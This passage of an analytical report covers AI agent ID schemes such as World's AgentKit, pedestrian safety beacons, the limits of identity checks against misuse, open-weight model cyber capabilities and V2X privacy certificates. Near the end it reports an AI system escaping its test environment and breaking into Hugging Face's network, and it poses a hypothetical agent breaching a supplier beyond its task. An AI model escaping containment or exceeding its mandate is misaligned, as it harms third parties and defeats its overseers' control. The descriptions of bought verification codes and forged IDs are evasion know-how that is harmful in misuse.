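Supporters of agent IDs anticipated this. Chan and colleagues suggest that sites could demand an ID from visitors who fail a CAPTCHA until better proof of personhood is available. They recommend only limited experiments with IDs and say that agents without one should still have access to services. South and colleagues want online spaces for humans to admit only agents backed by a verified person. Even an honest agent would then need someone to be verified before it could enter, although the proposal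 began as a way to spare people from proving anything.

### AgentKit and the person behind the agent

A registry of agents has the same weakness as Douceur's networks of strangers, because one person can register as many agents as they like. Base's *Register and sign in your agent* describes a registry check that confirms which agent sent a request. The check doesn't show how many people are behind a thousand agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that the number of agents using ERC-8004, a standard for such registries, grew from 337 at the start of 2026 to nearly 130,000 by March.

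The problem had appeared earlier in the year on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Within days of its launch, 1.6 million agents had registered. Nobody could reliably say how many people were behind them, or which posts came from people pretending to be bots, according to *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026).

World released AgentKit on 17 March 2026. It lets someone who has passed World's iris check lend that proof to one or more agents. An agent can then show a website that a real, unique person authorised it, without revealing who that person is. AgentKit works with x402, a system from Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets agents make small payments to websites. The Defiant quotes x402's founder, Erik Reppel, as saying that payments are "the 'how' of agentic commerce, but identity is the 'who.'"

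AgentLair (2026), a service that lets agents send email, explains how its check works:

1. The user registers the agent's cryptocurrency wallet in AgentBook, World's registry, with their World ID.
2. The agent asks to send an email and attaches a signed proof.
3. AgentLair checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous ID for the person behind it.
4. If the agent has used up its ordinary free allowance, AgentLair lets it send three more emails free because a verified person backs it.
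5. After that, the agent pays one cent per email through x402, as an unverified agent would have done from the start.

According to Exa's *World AgentKit*, the search service also gives registered agents some free access. At first, only developers with a verified World ID could use AgentKit. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports that World later opened it to individuals who want an agent to shop or make reservations for them.

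AgentKit doesn't fulfil the third duty. Priya's delegation token could show the shop who was buying the shoes, but AgentKit shows only that somebody authorised the agent. That doesn't help a landlord who wants to enforce a promise, and it would fall short of the Commission's guidelines, under which agents should disclose the person they act for. It is an advantage, though, for someone who doesn't want a shop to know their name.

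The proof does let a service count people. Suppose a spammer has 1,000 agents. If AgentLair gave each agent three extra free emails, the spammer could send 3,000 for free. If it counted by person, the spammer would get three free and pay about $30 for the other 2,997. That limits how many emails AgentLair gives away, but it won't stop anyone who expects to earn more than $30 from the spam. A limit per person matters more when the supply is fixed, as with concert tickets, because a tout with 1,000 agents would be willing to pay for every seat.

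The Defiant expects AgentKit to sharpen the long-running argument over World's iris scans.

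## How much safety beacons add to what the vehicle sees for itself

Several things have to go right before a beacon prevents a crash. The crash must be one that a warning could prevent, the pedestrian must have a working beacon, and the car must have a receiver. The car's own sensors must also have missed the pedestrian, because otherwise it would have braked anyway. Finally, the driver or the car must respond to the warning in time. If these conditions are independent, multiplying them gives the share of pedestrian crashes that beacons prevent:

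*A* = *k* × *c* × *e* × *m* × *s*

The starting point is the number of crashes that human drivers would have without beacons or automatic braking.

| | Ordinary cars, few beacons | Ordinary cars, many beacons | Robotaxis, many beacons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***k*: crashes that a warning could prevent** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ***c*: pedestrians with a working beacon** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ***e*: cars able to receive the signal** | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1 |
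| ***m*: cases the car's own sensors miss** | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| ***s*: warnings that lead to braking in time** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Crashes prevented out of 10,000** | About 3 | About 1,840 | About 200 |

The values of *m*, and of *e* in the first column, come from evidence, and the other inputs are invented. Europe's 2.5 million cars with V2X radios are about 1 percent of the roughly 250 million on its roads. For ordinary cars, IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces crashes by 27 percent, which leaves 73 percent. For robotaxis, Waymo reports 93 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

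Beacons prevent few collisions at first because pedestrians and cars both need equipment. If half the pedestrians have beacons and half the cars have receivers, a signal gets through in only a quarter of encounters. A robotaxi company can fit receivers to its whole fleet at once, but its cars already detect nearly everyone without them.

### What cars detect unaided

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

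| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrians** | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| **Cyclists** | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| **Motorcyclists** | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo produced these figures itself. It took its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and based the human figures on police records. People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human figures to compensate. That adjustment explains little of the gap, because without it human drivers would have had about 63 pedestrian crashes, and Waymo's 7 would still be 89 percent fewer. Seven is a small number, but even if Waymo was lucky and would normally have had 14, that would be about 85 percent below the adjusted human figure.

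*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) checks Waymo's overall crash record over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 81 percent fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. Waymo's own figure for its longer record is 82 percent. IIHS didn't publish separate results for pedestrians or cyclists, so those results depend on Waymo's analysis.

Even if beacons had prevented all seven pedestrian crashes, they would have prevented only one injury crash for every 39 million miles. Waymo's record is good evidence that a car can protect pedestrians without beacons, at least on ordinary streets in five American areas with mild winters. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

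Most cars have much simpler sensors, which perform worst when pedestrians are most at risk. IIHS found that automatic braking made no difference at night on roads without streetlights. About 77 percent of American pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by the American motoring association AAA. Advocates' case for beacons is strongest on unlit roads at night. If *m* is 1 there and the other inputs are those in the table's middle column, widespread beacons would prevent about 2,500 of every 10,000 crashes on those roads.

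Automatic braking for pedestrians at night is improving. AAA drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. None avoided the dummy in 2019, but newer versions avoided it 60 percent of the time in 2025, with large differences between models.

Speed makes the problem worse. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,894 tests on 212 vehicles. By day, the average system could brake in time to avoid an adult dummy at up to 67 km/h. At night, the limit was 49 km/h with dipped headlights and 67 km/h with full beams. Better headlights or street lighting could therefore restore much of the lost performance, and would help pedestrians with or without a beacon.

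Automatic braking also reduces what a beacon can add in the earlier example of a child stepping out from behind a van. A driver who took 0.66 seconds to react hit her at 38 km/h. If the car reacts by itself in 0.2 seconds, with the same brakes and no beacon, it hits her at 17 km/h. An earlier warning from a beacon would still help.

Nearly all new American cars now have some form of automatic braking, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A stricter federal standard would require it to work for pedestrians in the dark and at higher speeds. On 24 November 2026, the government proposed delaying the standard's main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected" in the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate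 by Two Years*. Tests of 2025 models had shown continuing trouble in low light and at high speed.

### When reflective clothing hides a pedestrian

Estonia's compulsory reflectors work because drivers notice them, but some automatic braking systems respond to reflectors very differently. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025), Kidd and Spivey drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards a dummy in various outfits. The table shows how much two of the cars slowed on average with dipped headlights, using figures from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The lit crosswalk was illuminated at 20 lux, the level the US government recommends.

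| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V, unlit | Honda CR-V, lit | Mazda CX-5, unlit | Mazda CX-5, lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| **White** | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| **Reflective jacket** | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| **Reflective strips on the limbs** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips, which resemble those on road workers' uniforms. Kidd said the moving strips help drivers recognise a person walking but probably confused the cars' sensors. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped for every outfit in every run except one, and in that run it slowed by more than 80 percent.

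AAA then tested full high-visibility outfits like those road workers wear. During the day, the cars avoided the dummy 95 percent of the time, according to AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). At night, the clothing improved one car's performance but made another fail to detect the dummy at all.

These results support arguments both for and against beacons. A beacon works whatever its owner is wearing, so it could help a road worker whom a camera misses. But these workers had already put on a signal for their own safety, and it made some cars less likely to stop. The Subaru also shows that a carmaker can fix the problem without requiring anything more of pedestrians.

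### Uneven detection by age and skin colour

Some detection software also performs worse for certain groups of people. In 2019, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern tested image-recognition systems on photographs of American streets and found them about 5 percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin. Low light and obstructions didn't explain the difference. In 2023, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, with a gap of about 7.5 points by skin colour. The summary of their final paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, still reported the age gap but no longer mentioned one for skin colour.

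The evidence is therefore stronger for children than for people with darker skin. Both teams tested research software on camera images, and their results may not apply to cars on sale. Skin colour should affect lidar and radar much less than it affects cameras, but a child is a smaller target for any sensor.

Regulators have begun to test for the age gap. In one of the American standard's tests, a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars in daylight, almost exactly the situation advocates use to argue for beacons. Regulators would need to repeat the tests with dummies of different skin tones to check for a gap by skin colour. Beacons could in principle reduce both gaps, because a radio signal is the same whoever sends it, but they would not help a child without a phone.

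### Phones on real streets

The value of *s* depends heavily on whether the car receives an accurate position, which phones have had trouble providing. Tampa's expressway authority planned three pedestrian apps for a connected-vehicle trial. It abandoned the links between phones and cars because the phones reported positions too slowly and imprecisely for safety warnings, according to ITS Digest's *Tampa Hillsborough Expressway Authority and HNTB*. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Tampa Connected Vehicle Pilot Identified Smartphone Limitations* (2021) adds that some phones couldn't report which way their owner was heading, and that phones that had used a public Wi-Fi network tended to reconnect to it instead of to the roadside unit.

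The US government's GPS website gives a typical phone accuracy of 4.9 metres under open sky. Many pavements are about 2 metres wide. Suppose someone is walking down the middle of one, a metre from the kerb, and the phone's sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The phone will then place them in the road about 37 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of half a metre, this falls to about 2 percent. (The bell curve is a simplification.)

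Each message includes an error estimate, so the car can detect when a position is poor, but it must then either ignore the message or brake for people who are safely on the pavement. Tall buildings make positions less accurate by blocking and reflecting satellite signals. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Piloting Connected Vehicle Technology in New York City's Dense Urban Environment* (2022) describes how engineers in the city's trial had to work around the distortion that these "urban canyons" caused.

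Delay seems to be a smaller problem. *A Mobile Application to Secure Pedestrians Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Tessier, Merdrignac and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an app that warns pedestrians of a possible collision through the mobile network. Alerts took less than 100 milliseconds on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time. Position errors caused occasional false alarms. Most participants liked the idea of alerts in poor visibility.

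After giving up on phones, Tampa put lidar at a crosswalk to track pedestrians, and a roadside unit passed warnings to equipped cars. *Safety Impact Assessment of THEA Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Applications* (Lam, Chupp and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the alerts from this and six other warning systems. About 320 vehicles received 8,073 alerts between March 2019 and June 2020. In one false alarm, a car received a warning about a pedestrian two blocks away. In a survey described by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2022), about half the drivers who answered thought the pedestrian warnings helped them avoid collisions, but only 13 to 41 people answered about each type of alert.

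A trial in College Station, Texas, reversed the usual arrangement by having the vehicle send the signal, so pedestrians didn't need to carry anything. Researchers fitted radios to 49 university buses and five intersections. When an equipped bus was about to turn across a crosswalk, a loudspeaker announced "Caution bus turning" and a bus-shaped sign lit up. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Smarter Intersections Pilot Project* (2025) reports that the system detected equipped buses with 99 percent accuracy over four months. It also reports that 88 percent of the people interviewed at the crossings thought the alerts helped at least some of those crossing.

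The project cost about $1.9 million, including roughly $63,000 of equipment per intersection and $3,400 per bus. Four months at five intersections is too short a trial to show whether injuries fell. The 99 percent figure also covers only equipped buses, so a delivery lorry could turn without an announcement.

College Station, Texas, and New York also tried apps that help blind and partially sighted people cross the road. Six people, three of them with impaired vision, tested the Texas app and gave positive feedback. In New York, 24 people with vision disabilities used an app to cross at four intersections, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. C2SMART, the research centre that worked on the test, reports that they rated the app's safety and guidance well, though the centre's lead researcher said such apps needed refinement. These apps may be valuable because they give the user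 information about the crossing, whether or not cars can receive a beacon.

### One second in a simulation

These trials were too small to show whether beacons reduce injuries, so engineers also use simulations. *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car approaching a crossing pedestrian at 54 km/h. The car hit the pedestrian when it received no radio message, but with one it started braking about a second earlier and avoided the collision. The same thing happened with a motorcyclist at an intersection. When the car followed a slower e-scooter, it avoided a collision with or without the message.

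The result of the simulation by He and colleagues depends on two assumptions that favour radio: messages arrived instantly and reliably, and the car's own sensors reached only 20 metres. The simulated car hit a pedestrian at 54 km/h, a speed at which the average car in the tests by Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues could stop in daylight. The simulation is therefore a better guide to a dark road or a blocked view than to an ordinary crossing in daylight.

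### Crowds and batteries

In a crowd, beacons can interfere with one another because they share a radio channel. To reduce this interference, the European standard groups 3 to 20 people within a few metres into a cluster. But devices have to exchange messages to join and maintain the cluster, which uses some of the capacity that clustering is meant to save. *Non-Negotiated Implicit ETSI VAM Clustering* (Valle, Bleckert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one earlier simulation, requests to join and the loss of a cluster's leader triggered 78 percent of the messages.

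Valle and colleagues propose that each device listen to its neighbours' ordinary messages and stop transmitting if one of them already covers it. In their simulations, this reduced channel load by about 20 percent compared with the standard method. As traffic got denser, the share of cyclists from whom a message had arrived within the last three seconds fell under both methods, but it stayed higher under theirs.

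Clustering can also make an individual harder to detect. Two cyclists riding in opposite directions may briefly share a cluster, with one device transmitting for both. Position errors of less than a metre could put people in the wrong cluster, a problem Valle and colleagues left for future work.

Battery use may be less of an obstacle than it seems. *Open-source framework for simulation of services based on Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (Petrov, Sleiman and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy a Samsung phone used to send messages over the mobile network in two Slovak towns. Energy use depended much more on the number of messages per second than on their size, but each message took less energy as the phone sent them more often. The paper's formula implies that sending ten 300-byte messages a second uses only about 1.7 times as much energy as sending one a second. The study tested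 a single phone model and didn't report how many hours of battery life the messages would use up.

### When silence looks like an empty road

Better phones and more receivers would raise the benefit in the formula, but they would also create a new danger. As more people carry beacons, it becomes more reasonable to treat a missing signal as evidence that nobody is there.

Suppose a car passes a parked van, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone hidden behind it is about to step out. Call this probability *p*, and let *c* be the share of pedestrians whose beacons the car would receive. If the car receives nothing, Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone is there:

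*P*(person | silence) = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

If *c* is 90 percent and a car passes 100,000 such vans, 1,000 of them have a person behind them, and 900 of those people send a signal. The car receives no signal at the other 99,100 vans, 100 of which hide a person. Receiving no signal therefore lowers the chance that someone is behind a van from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

Now suppose the designer has the car slow from 50 to 30 km/h whenever the chance exceeds 0.5 percent. As in the earlier examples, it can stop for someone who steps out 15 metres ahead at 30 km/h but not at 50. (All these inputs are illustrative.)

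| Pedestrians with working beacons | Chance of a person, given silence | Speed past a silent van | People the car can't stop for, per 100,000 vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 30 km/h | 0 |
| 50% | Just over 0.5% | 30 km/h | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4% | 50 km/h | 400 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 50 km/h | 100 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 50 km/h | 10 |

When no pedestrians have beacons, the car slows for every van and can stop for everyone. Once just over half have them, the car no longer slows for vans with no beacon signal behind them, so pedestrians without beacons lose that protection. Further adoption leaves fewer people in danger, but those still without a beacon face the same danger at 99 percent adoption as at 60.

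This can happen even when the probabilities are correct and the designer applies the same threshold throughout. Driving software that learns from recorded trips could pick up the behaviour without anyone deliberately programming it, if most pedestrians in the recordings had beacons. A human driver might do the same after months in which every pedestrian appeared on the dashboard, and a pedestrian in College Station could come to treat a silent loudspeaker as permission to cross.

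This can be prevented by a design rule under which a signal may make the car more cautious, but the lack of one must never make it less cautious. The car calculates a safe speed as if beacons didn't exist. If it receives a signal, it calculates a second speed that accounts for the signal and drives at the lower of the two. With this rule, the car passes every silent van at 30 km/h, however many people have beacons.

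Engineers must also estimate *p* from everyone who steps out, with or without a signal. If they count only pedestrians who surprised the car, *p* will shrink as more people get beacons, and the car will speed up after all. A regulator can test the result by running the same course twice, with the dummies' beacons off both times and the car's receiver on only in the second run. The car should be at least as careful in the second run as in the first.

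Under this rule, the car can't save time by driving faster when it detects no beacon, and the carmaker can't use beacons to justify cheaper sensors. In return, a missing beacon can't make the car speed up, though a fake or misplaced one can still make it slow down needlessly.

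## How far user checks and personhood proofs stop misuse

A beacon prevents a crash only if the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. In the same way, a user check prevents harm only if the person it turns away would have done harm and can't do it by another route. Suppose a check turns away 60 percent of the people who want to misuse a service, and three-quarters of them go on to do the same thing elsewhere. The check has prevented 15 percent of the misuse. (The figures are invented.)

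### The price of an account

Checks limit misuse that needs many accounts mainly by making each account more expensive. The most common check is a code sent by text message, which is supposed to show that someone with a phone is signing up. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index of these vendors' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

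In the year to July 2025, the price of a verification code averaged $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices to SIM card costs and photo ID rules.

Suppose a spammer wants 10,000 accounts and earns $2 from each before the platform bans it. This example uses invented earnings and real prices. The World ID price is the lowest that a Chinese news outlet reported in 2023.

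| Check on each account | Price per account | Cost of 10,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $0 | $0 | $20,000 profit |
| **Phone code, UK** | $0.10 | $1,000 | $19,000 profit |
| **Phone code, Japan** | $4.93 | $49,300 | $29,300 loss |
| **One account per World ID** | $30 | $300,000 | $280,000 loss |

Some purchases fail, which raises the real price of a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 percent with another. At 26 cents a try, with no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 with the first vendor and 29 cents with the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number, since platforms can recognise many virtual numbers but can't easily tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

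Japan's high price protects Japanese users on only some platforms. A spammer can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it anywhere, so spammers on Facebook can pay the lowest price in the world. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so anyone posing as a local has a reason to buy a local number. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram. The researchers think influence campaigns probably caused the increase, which would mean that prices of around a dollar an account didn't deter them.

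The one-per-person credential does best in the table, but its advantage shrinks if a spammer uses it on many services, because a World ID banned by one service still works at others. If the spammer uses each World ID to open an account at each of 20 services, the price falls to $1.50 per account and the campaign makes a $100,000 profit. SIM cards have the same weakness, since one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms.

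The price of an account also deters people only when each account earns little. It could make fake reviews and mass spam unprofitable, but someone who expects to take $5,000 from a romance-scam victim will still pay $30. A hacker who wants help from a powerful AI model may need only one account.

Governments can raise the price of account verifications without asking anything more of users. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors suspended sales of Russian verifications but kept selling those from other countries.

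### Credentials that change hands

People were already selling Worldcoin credentials on a black market in May 2023, two months before the project's official launch. The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) cites a Chinese outlet's report that buyers paid as little as $30, and says the company acknowledged the problem. The sellers were in Cambodia, Kenya and a few other countries. According to Gizmodo, Worldcoin said they were transferring verified World IDs, not iris scans, to apps on other people's phones.

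The sale of World IDs is hard to prevent because a real person visits the Orb, collects the free cryptocurrency and then sells the ID. The limit of one ID per person does restrict supply. But World now has more than 18 million verified people, and if one in a thousand were willing to sell, a buyer could still find 18,000 IDs. World's later face check on the phone should make a sold ID less useful, although the original owner could still rent it out and show their face when asked.

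The trade seems to have continued in some form. Morse, in *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto*, describes a group in Berlin that reportedly took almost $700,000 in Worldcoin tokens. In 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT said that a black market in verified accounts had undermined the project's purpose, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. These reports show that people trade World IDs, but they don't give the share that has changed hands, which a service would need to know before relying on the IDs.

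Accounts that have passed government ID checks are for sale too. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a Chinese-language wholesaler advertising TikTok accounts as already "real-name" verified, and another site selling trusted Google Ads accounts for between £5 and €300. Sellers can lie, so the advertisements show demand for such accounts but not how many work.

A fraudster may also forge the evidence. In 2024 the news outlet 404 Media reported that a website was selling realistic images of fake identity documents for $15, and 404 Media's reporter used one to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's check. This single case doesn't show how often such forgeries succeed. In a more systematic test of fake faces in 2023, the US standards institute NIST tried 82 detection programs on nine types of fake. Some programs caught two or three types, but none caught all nine, and AI-generated video has become much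 more convincing since.

Insiders can help criminals get past a check that would otherwise stop them. In 2025 Coinbase, another cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy the records of about 70,000 customers, including images of their identity documents. With such images, thieves can present genuine documents that belong to someone else.

### What 11.4 million bans can't show

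AI companies publish figures on the misuse they catch. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the 2025 edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* and the January and July 2026 updates. The company began checking some users' identities in April 2026, so the last period includes about three months of checks.

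Anthropic's figures don't show that the checks caused the increase in bans. The company attributes its enforcement to detection and monitoring, and doesn't say how many bans followed an identity check. Its total includes bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, as well as for dangerous requests. Growth in users could also explain part of the increase.

Even a perfect check might raise or lower the number of bans. A spammer who opens 500 free accounts adds 500 bans if Anthropic finds them all, but only one if a check keeps the spammer out after the first ban. People who fail the check could also lose their accounts, which would raise the total.

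Anthropic publishes one measure of its wrongful bans. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or more than one for every ten appeals. The number of wrongful bans could be much higher, because a wrongly banned user may open an account with a competitor instead of appealing.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI later found a Cambodian scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who ran fabricated American and Chinese immigrant personas on several social networks and asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection. OpenAI learned much more about what these people were doing from the tip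 and the work reports than it would have from a passport check.

These cases favour monitoring partly because OpenAI found them by investigating users' activity. If an identity check had discouraged a scammer from signing up, OpenAI would have had no activity to investigate and no case to publish.

Checks and monitoring also depend on each other. In the spam example, suppose monitoring gets twice as fast, so each account earns $1 before the ban instead of $2. If accounts are free, the spammer opens more of them, but if each costs $1.50, the campaign loses money. The check and the faster monitoring both contribute to that result, but a count of bans can't separate their effects.

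None of these figures comes from a controlled test of whether identity checks reduce misuse. A company could run one by requiring ID from a random half of the accounts its monitoring has flagged, then comparing misuse in the two halves over the next few months. It would also need to look for banned users who return under new names and, ideally, for signs that they have moved to another service.

In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. Malicious comments fell only from 13.9 percent of the total that year to 13.0 percent the next, according to the country's communications regulator. This comparison is crude because it has no control group. Insults are also a poor test of the argument about the price of accounts, since an angry commenter needs only one. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012.

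### Models that require no account

Someone who fails a check can instead download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run on their own computers. The model's developer can't ban these users or see what they ask. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measures how much ability such a user gives up. It uses an index from Lee and Barry's employer, the research group Epoch AI, that combines several cybersecurity tests.

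The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made a similar estimate in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the earlier GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025. GLM-5.2 also cost less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17, on tasks that both models solved every time.

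A downloaded model may also refuse nothing. GLM-5.2 attempted every offensive hacking task in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Out of caution, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, but by October anyone could download the model. The same article mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

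People who misuse AI already combine tools from several companies. OpenAI described a returning influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. If a strict check at one company leads such a group to use only downloaded models, that company also can no longer watch the group and warn others.

Scammers can switch AI models much more easily than they can switch the platforms where they meet their victims. A scammer can write messages with any of a dozen models, but has to be on Tinder to reach people who use Tinder. For bulk scams, limiting accounts at the dating site should therefore prevent more harm than the same limit at the AI company. Hackers don't have to join a comparable platform to reach their victims, and checking who uses the most capable models mainly delays them.

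### What defenders do with six months

AISI calls the gap a time for preparation, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have something similar without safeguards. Six months is long compared with the time a careful organisation needs to install a fix. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days across 13,000 organisations in an annual survey of security breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. But these organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited by attackers, down from 38 percent the year before. A six-month delay only postpones attacks on flaws that organisations never fix.

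Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who had helped find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. By then, progress depended on how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws rather than how fast they could find them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Nearly five months after the launch, the total had reached 26,153 findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only 202 as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421, or 1.6 percent. Some of the rest were probably not real vulnerabilities, since Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of them. But the maintainers had not yet heard about most of the findings, because people had to review each one first. More reviewers and more help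 for the maintainers might have achieved as much as a longer delay.

Publishing a fix creates a risk because attackers can study it before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that, in offline tests, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The team couldn't do the same with Chrome, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A delay therefore helps defenders only once the fix is on users' machines.

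People also disagree about how much harm the delay prevents. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from April. He expected more attacks as existing trends accelerated, but not a disaster. A surge of critical vulnerabilities followed within weeks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that an attacker who finds a flaw must still complete several steps before anyone is hurt.

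His argument weakens the case for strict checks but doesn't remove it. If open release mostly makes attacks happen sooner, then delaying it gives defenders extra months, and the more they patch in that time, the more the delay helps. User checks help in the same way, but they can delay attackers only until open models catch up with closed ones.

### When nobody is misusing the model

Identity checks are designed for cases where the danger comes from the user. In July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing found new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, describes the incident as a complete cyberattack that the AI carried out on its own. OpenAI was running the test itself, so there was no outside customer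 to check. A more secure test environment or closer monitoring of the AI's actions might have stopped the attack.

The same could happen with a verified customer. Suppose someone with top-tier access asks an agent to test their own company's network, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network to finish the job. The customer has passed every check and asked for nothing improper. Checking their passport would help investigators trace the task to them, but it would not have prevented the break-in.

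## Whether the signals can be kept from tracking people

A record of who gave an AI agent its task helps investigators after a break-in, but whoever holds the record can also use it to follow people who have done nothing wrong. Critics conclude that any signal people have to send will end up being used for surveillance. Engineers reply that a signal can protect someone without identifying them, because a car only has to detect that a person is there.

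### Twenty names a week

The most private beacon would send only its position. But then anyone with a radio could broadcast the positions of pedestrians who don't exist, and drivers who received enough false warnings would switch the system off. Signatures and certificates prevent this, but if a certificate never changes, a receiver can use it to recognize the same beacon each time, even when the person carrying it is out of sight.

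Engineers try to prevent tracking with pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier and are soon replaced. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018) describe the American version in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*. They designed it for cars but noted that pedestrians' and cyclists' devices might be added later.

In an early trial, each certificate worked for one particular five-minute period, so a car needed 105,120 a year. Most cars are parked for most of the day, so more than 95 percent of the certificates would have gone unused. The later design gives each car at least 20 certificates a week, all valid at once, and has it switch about every five minutes. That cuts the minimum to about 1,040 a year, but the car has to reuse them. If someone drives 50 minutes a day, five days a week, the car goes through 50 five-minute periods and uses each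 of its 20 certificates two or three times. A listener who picks up the same certificate on Monday and Thursday can link the two trips.

The design divides the work so that no single organisation can tell which certificates belong to which car:

1. The car holds a long-term enrolment certificate, which acts as its passport. It sends one request to a registration authority, through a proxy that hides its network address.
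2. The registration authority checks that the car is entitled to certificates, turns the request into many, shuffles them with other cars' requests and passes them on.
3. A separate pseudonym certificate authority signs each certificate without knowing whose it is, and encrypts it so that only the car can read it.
4. Two linkage authorities each contribute to a value hidden in every certificate. These values let the system cancel a faulty car's certificates without exposing the ones it used before the fault.

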